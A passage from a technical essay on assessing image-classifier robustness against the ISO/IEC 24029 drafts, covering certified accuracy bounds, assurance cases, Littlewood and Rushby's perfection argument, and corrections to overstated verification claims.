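The draft's tests also have only two results, pass and fail. If the 150 inconclusive images did not count as failures, the rate would be 23%. The agreed threshold therefore needs a rule for how to count inconclusive results.

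The test data must be representative of the domain of use and cover as much of it as possible. An assessor may divide the domain into parts if the division is justified, and each part must then meet its own threshold. If the minimum certified accuracy were 50% for both day and night, the road camera would pass by day with 80% and fail at night with 20%, even though its overall figure is 62%. The draft also treats a change in the proportions of different inputs as a separate robustness concern. For example, a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers may perform differently overall if 80% of the speakers are men.

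After deployment, the organisation must collect data representative of actual use and test the network against the same thresholds, at regular intervals that depend on the risk. If the deployed hardware uses different arithmetic, the draft recommends testing the effect statistically. These tests can show that accuracy has hardly changed, but they cannot establish that the proofs still hold under the new arithmetic.

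For adversarial robustness, the draft proposes measuring the misclassification rate under attacks such as projected gradient descent, with a fixed maximum perturbation. This gives empirical robust accuracy (77% in the running example), which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### What the two parts say about combining evidence

The draft contrasts formal verification, which can be sound but may be incomplete, with statistical methods, which are not sound but can explore the entire input space and find counterexamples. "Explore" here can only mean that a sampler may draw inputs from anywhere in the space, since no sampler could draw every possible image.

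Both parts recommend using the two approaches together. Part 2 calls formal methods complementary to other methods, and Part 3 says that statistical exploration can reinforce any robustness assessment. In a rationale for Part 2, BSI, the British standards body, says that statistical and empirical methods are for building a first validation framework and formal methods are for establishing strong properties. Neither the draft of Part 3 nor the freely available clauses of Part 2 contain a rule for combining proofs and a sample into one claim.

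The confidence bound on certified accuracy already provides such a rule, because it counts each proof as one success in a random sample. But the calculation relies on premises that neither the verifier nor the sample can establish, so an assessor needs a way to state them.

### An argument with its assumptions attached

Safety engineers use an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, or has some other required property, in a stated environment. In the notation that Dong and colleagues use, an argument supports a claim using narrower claims and, ultimately, evidence. Any assumption the argument needs becomes a side-claim that requires its own support.

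The assurance case for a robot starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe. The first step replaces this vague claim with the precise claim that the system meets a list of safety requirements, and a side-claim states that meeting them is enough. Further steps divide the requirements among the components. One of the resulting claims is that the classifier's probability of mislabelling the next input is below a required value, at a stated confidence. The cell-based reliability estimate provides the evidence for that claim.

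The required value comes from the system as a whole. For an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment, Dong and colleagues traced how a misclassified object could lead to erratic navigation and then to the loss of a safe distance. A fault tree, which shows how component failures combine into a system failure, converts the tolerable probability of that outcome into limits for each component. They suggest deciding what is tolerable by comparison with the human divers or remote operators who do the job now.

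A similar argument for the running example could have this main claim: under any attack within 2/255, the classifier labels at least 59.4% of images correctly, at 95% confidence. The calculation is the confidence bound combined with the theorem that links certified accuracy to accuracy under attack. It needs these side-claims:

| Side-claim | Possible support |
|---|---|
| The 620 "verified" verdicts are right for the deployed network | Results on benchmarks with known answers, a second verifier, an allowance for rounding |
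| The recorded labels are right, and no change within 2/255 alters the true label | Relabelling by several people, who also view altered images |
| The test images are a random sample that played no part in choosing the network | Records of the sampling and of when the developer fixed the network |
| Images in use arise as the test images did | Regular samples from the deployed camera |
| An attacker can change each value by at most 2/255 and cannot choose the image | An analysis of who has access to the camera and its signal |

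Even if every row is strongly supported, the system may need more than 59.4%. If the fault tree requires 99%, the argument shows only how far the classifier falls short.

Robustness can also improve while reliability gets worse. Dong and colleagues trained the traffic-sign detector of a small ground robot to resist attacks. Its average precision on test images, a measure of detection quality, fell from 0.99 to 0.80. They interpret the results as showing that such training risks reducing reliability when it lowers ordinary performance too much. An assessor could miss this if the assurance case included only a robustness requirement.

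Their unfinished template develops the argument for classification but leaves open whether the system locates objects accurately, detects them in time and tracks them reliably. They admit that some of their assumptions are hard to justify. The notation makes unsupported assumptions easy to find, though it can't make them true.

### Proof as evidence that a program has no faults

Proof has a different role in an older argument about software. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a safety system with two channels, either of which can shut down a plant. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail, however long it runs.

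Their model was the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its primary channel had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel was hard-wired and much simpler.

Let p_A be the probability that A fails on the next demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on which demand comes next. For known values of p_A and p_B, the probability of system failure is therefore at most

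p_A × p_B.

Engineers cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels in this way, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Assessors must also allow for causes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. If the probability is 10⁻⁵ for such causes, 10⁻³ for a failure of A and 10⁻² for an imperfect B, the total is about 10⁻³ × 10⁻² + 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

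A formal proof is strong evidence that p_B is small, but it does not make p_B zero, because the specification may be wrong, the proof tool may have a fault, or the proof may leave out part of the channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. If testing or analysis finds a single fault, the claim of perfection fails, and the whole channel needs replacing.

### Why scattered certificates do not give this probability

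A claim that a channel is perfect applies to every demand it could receive, but a certificate covers only one small region of inputs. In the running example, that claim is false because the network misclassifies some of the test images.

Even a perfect test result would be strong evidence only against common failures, not rare ones. Suppose that all 1,000 images are correctly labelled and verified, and that an assessor had thought it equally likely beforehand that every image from the distribution would succeed or that one in a million would fail. A network with that failure rate would pass all 1,000 checks with probability 0.999, so the result raises the assessor's probability of perfection only from 50% to 50.03%. If the alternative were a failure rate of 1%, the same result would raise it to 99.996%.

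Littlewood and Rushby cite a proof that the longer a system runs without failure, the more an observer should attribute its record to perfection rather than to a very small failure rate. In the example with a failure rate of one in a million, about three million successes would raise the probability of perfection from 50% to 95%. The support depends on the number of successes, and each certificate counts as only one.

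Some proofs about neural networks do fit the argument about perfection. The proofs for collision-avoidance networks, for example, can cover every demand in a range of situations. The argument may also fit a program that certifies each input as it arrives. The certifier that Tobler and colleagues wrote in Dafny has a proof covering every input it could receive, so an assessor can reasonably give a probability that the certifier is free of faults.

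Littlewood and Rushby recommend a similar arrangement, in which a simple, formally verified monitor watches a complex channel. But they warn that the monitor has to check a property that matters for the safety of the whole system. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel although other tanks held plenty. The computer in charge had sent the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. The aircraft's warning computer ignored a separate low-fuel warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed.

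A certifier checks only that a label is stable, so even a perfect one can certify a wrong label. The probability that the certifier is perfect therefore supports the claim "no change within the radius alters this label", but not the claim "this label is correct".

### The running example as a defensible claim

A complete claim needs some details that the running example has left open. Suppose the images come from one year of the road camera's recordings, the verifier is α,β-CROWN with 100 seconds per image, and each proof leaves enough margin for rounding errors of up to 0.0005 in each score. The assessor could then write:

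> The assessor drew 1,000 images at random from one year of the camera's recordings, after the developer had fixed the network. The network labelled 940 of them correctly. For 620 of these, α,β-CROWN proved that no change of up to 2/255 in each colour value alters the label, allowing for rounding errors of up to 0.0005 in each score. It found counterexamples for 170 and reached no verdict on the other 150 within 100 seconds per image. At 95% confidence, at least 59.4% of images from the same source would be correctly labelled and verified. If the recorded labels are right and no change of this size alters the true label, the network labels at least that share correctly under any attack that stays within 2/255 and does not choose which image to alter. The claim holds in use only while images arise as they did in that year, when about 70% were taken in daytime.

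Almost every phrase needs correcting in the shorter version a developer might prefer: "Formal verification guarantees that the system resists 62% of adversarial attacks in operation."

| Phrase | Correction |
|---|---|
| "Formal verification guarantees" | The proofs cover 620 test images. The figure for new images is a statistical bound with a 5% chance of error. |
| "the system" | The verifier examined the classifier, not the camera, the image processing or the response to each label. |
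| "resists 62%" | The share is of images, not attacks: 62.0% of the test images, and at least 59.4% of images from the same source. |
| "of adversarial attacks" | The proofs cover changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. Larger changes, such as drawn lines, lie outside them. |
| "in operation" | The bound applies while images in use arise as the test images did. With 60% night images, the certified share would be about 44%. |

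The second overclaim is "The classifier complies with ISO/IEC 24029-2 because a sound verifier found no fault in 77% of cases, so users can trust every certified answer."

| Phrase | Correction |
|---|---|
| "complies with ISO/IEC 24029-2" | The assessor used a formal method. A stability criterion holds on 620 stated regions, not on the camera's domain of use. |
| "a sound verifier" | The verifier's method is sound, but its program may contain errors. The claim should name the version and the checks on it. |
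| "found no fault in 77% of cases" | The verifier proved 62.0% of the images robust and reached no verdict on another 15.0%. |
| "users can trust every certified answer" | No change within 2/255 alters a certified answer, but the answer may be wrong. |

### What the assessor must disclose

Seven items let a reader check such a claim. The last column shows how far the draft of Part 3 and the freely available clauses of Part 2 already call for them.

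| Item | What to state | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Model and arithmetic | The exact network file, number format, hardware and allowance for rounding | The draft requires assessments of changed arithmetic to consider each operation and any reordering |
| Norm and radius | The distance, the radius and the scale of the input values | Part 2 requires a stability criterion to define the domain, the output values and the expected property |
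| Sampling of test inputs | The source, the method of selection, any exclusions and any earlier use of the images | The draft requires documentation and justification of how the data were acquired |
| All outcome counts | Misclassified, verified, refuted and inconclusive images, with the counting rule | Part 2 names the three possible results but does not ask for counts |
| Verifier and time limit | The version, settings, memory and time per image, and any repeated runs | None |
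| Confidence bound | The method, the confidence level and any correction for choosing among networks or radii | None for the pass rule, which uses the measured rate |
| Assumed conditions of use | The mix of inputs, the limits on attackers and the date of the last check | The draft requires a documented domain of use and regular tests on new data |
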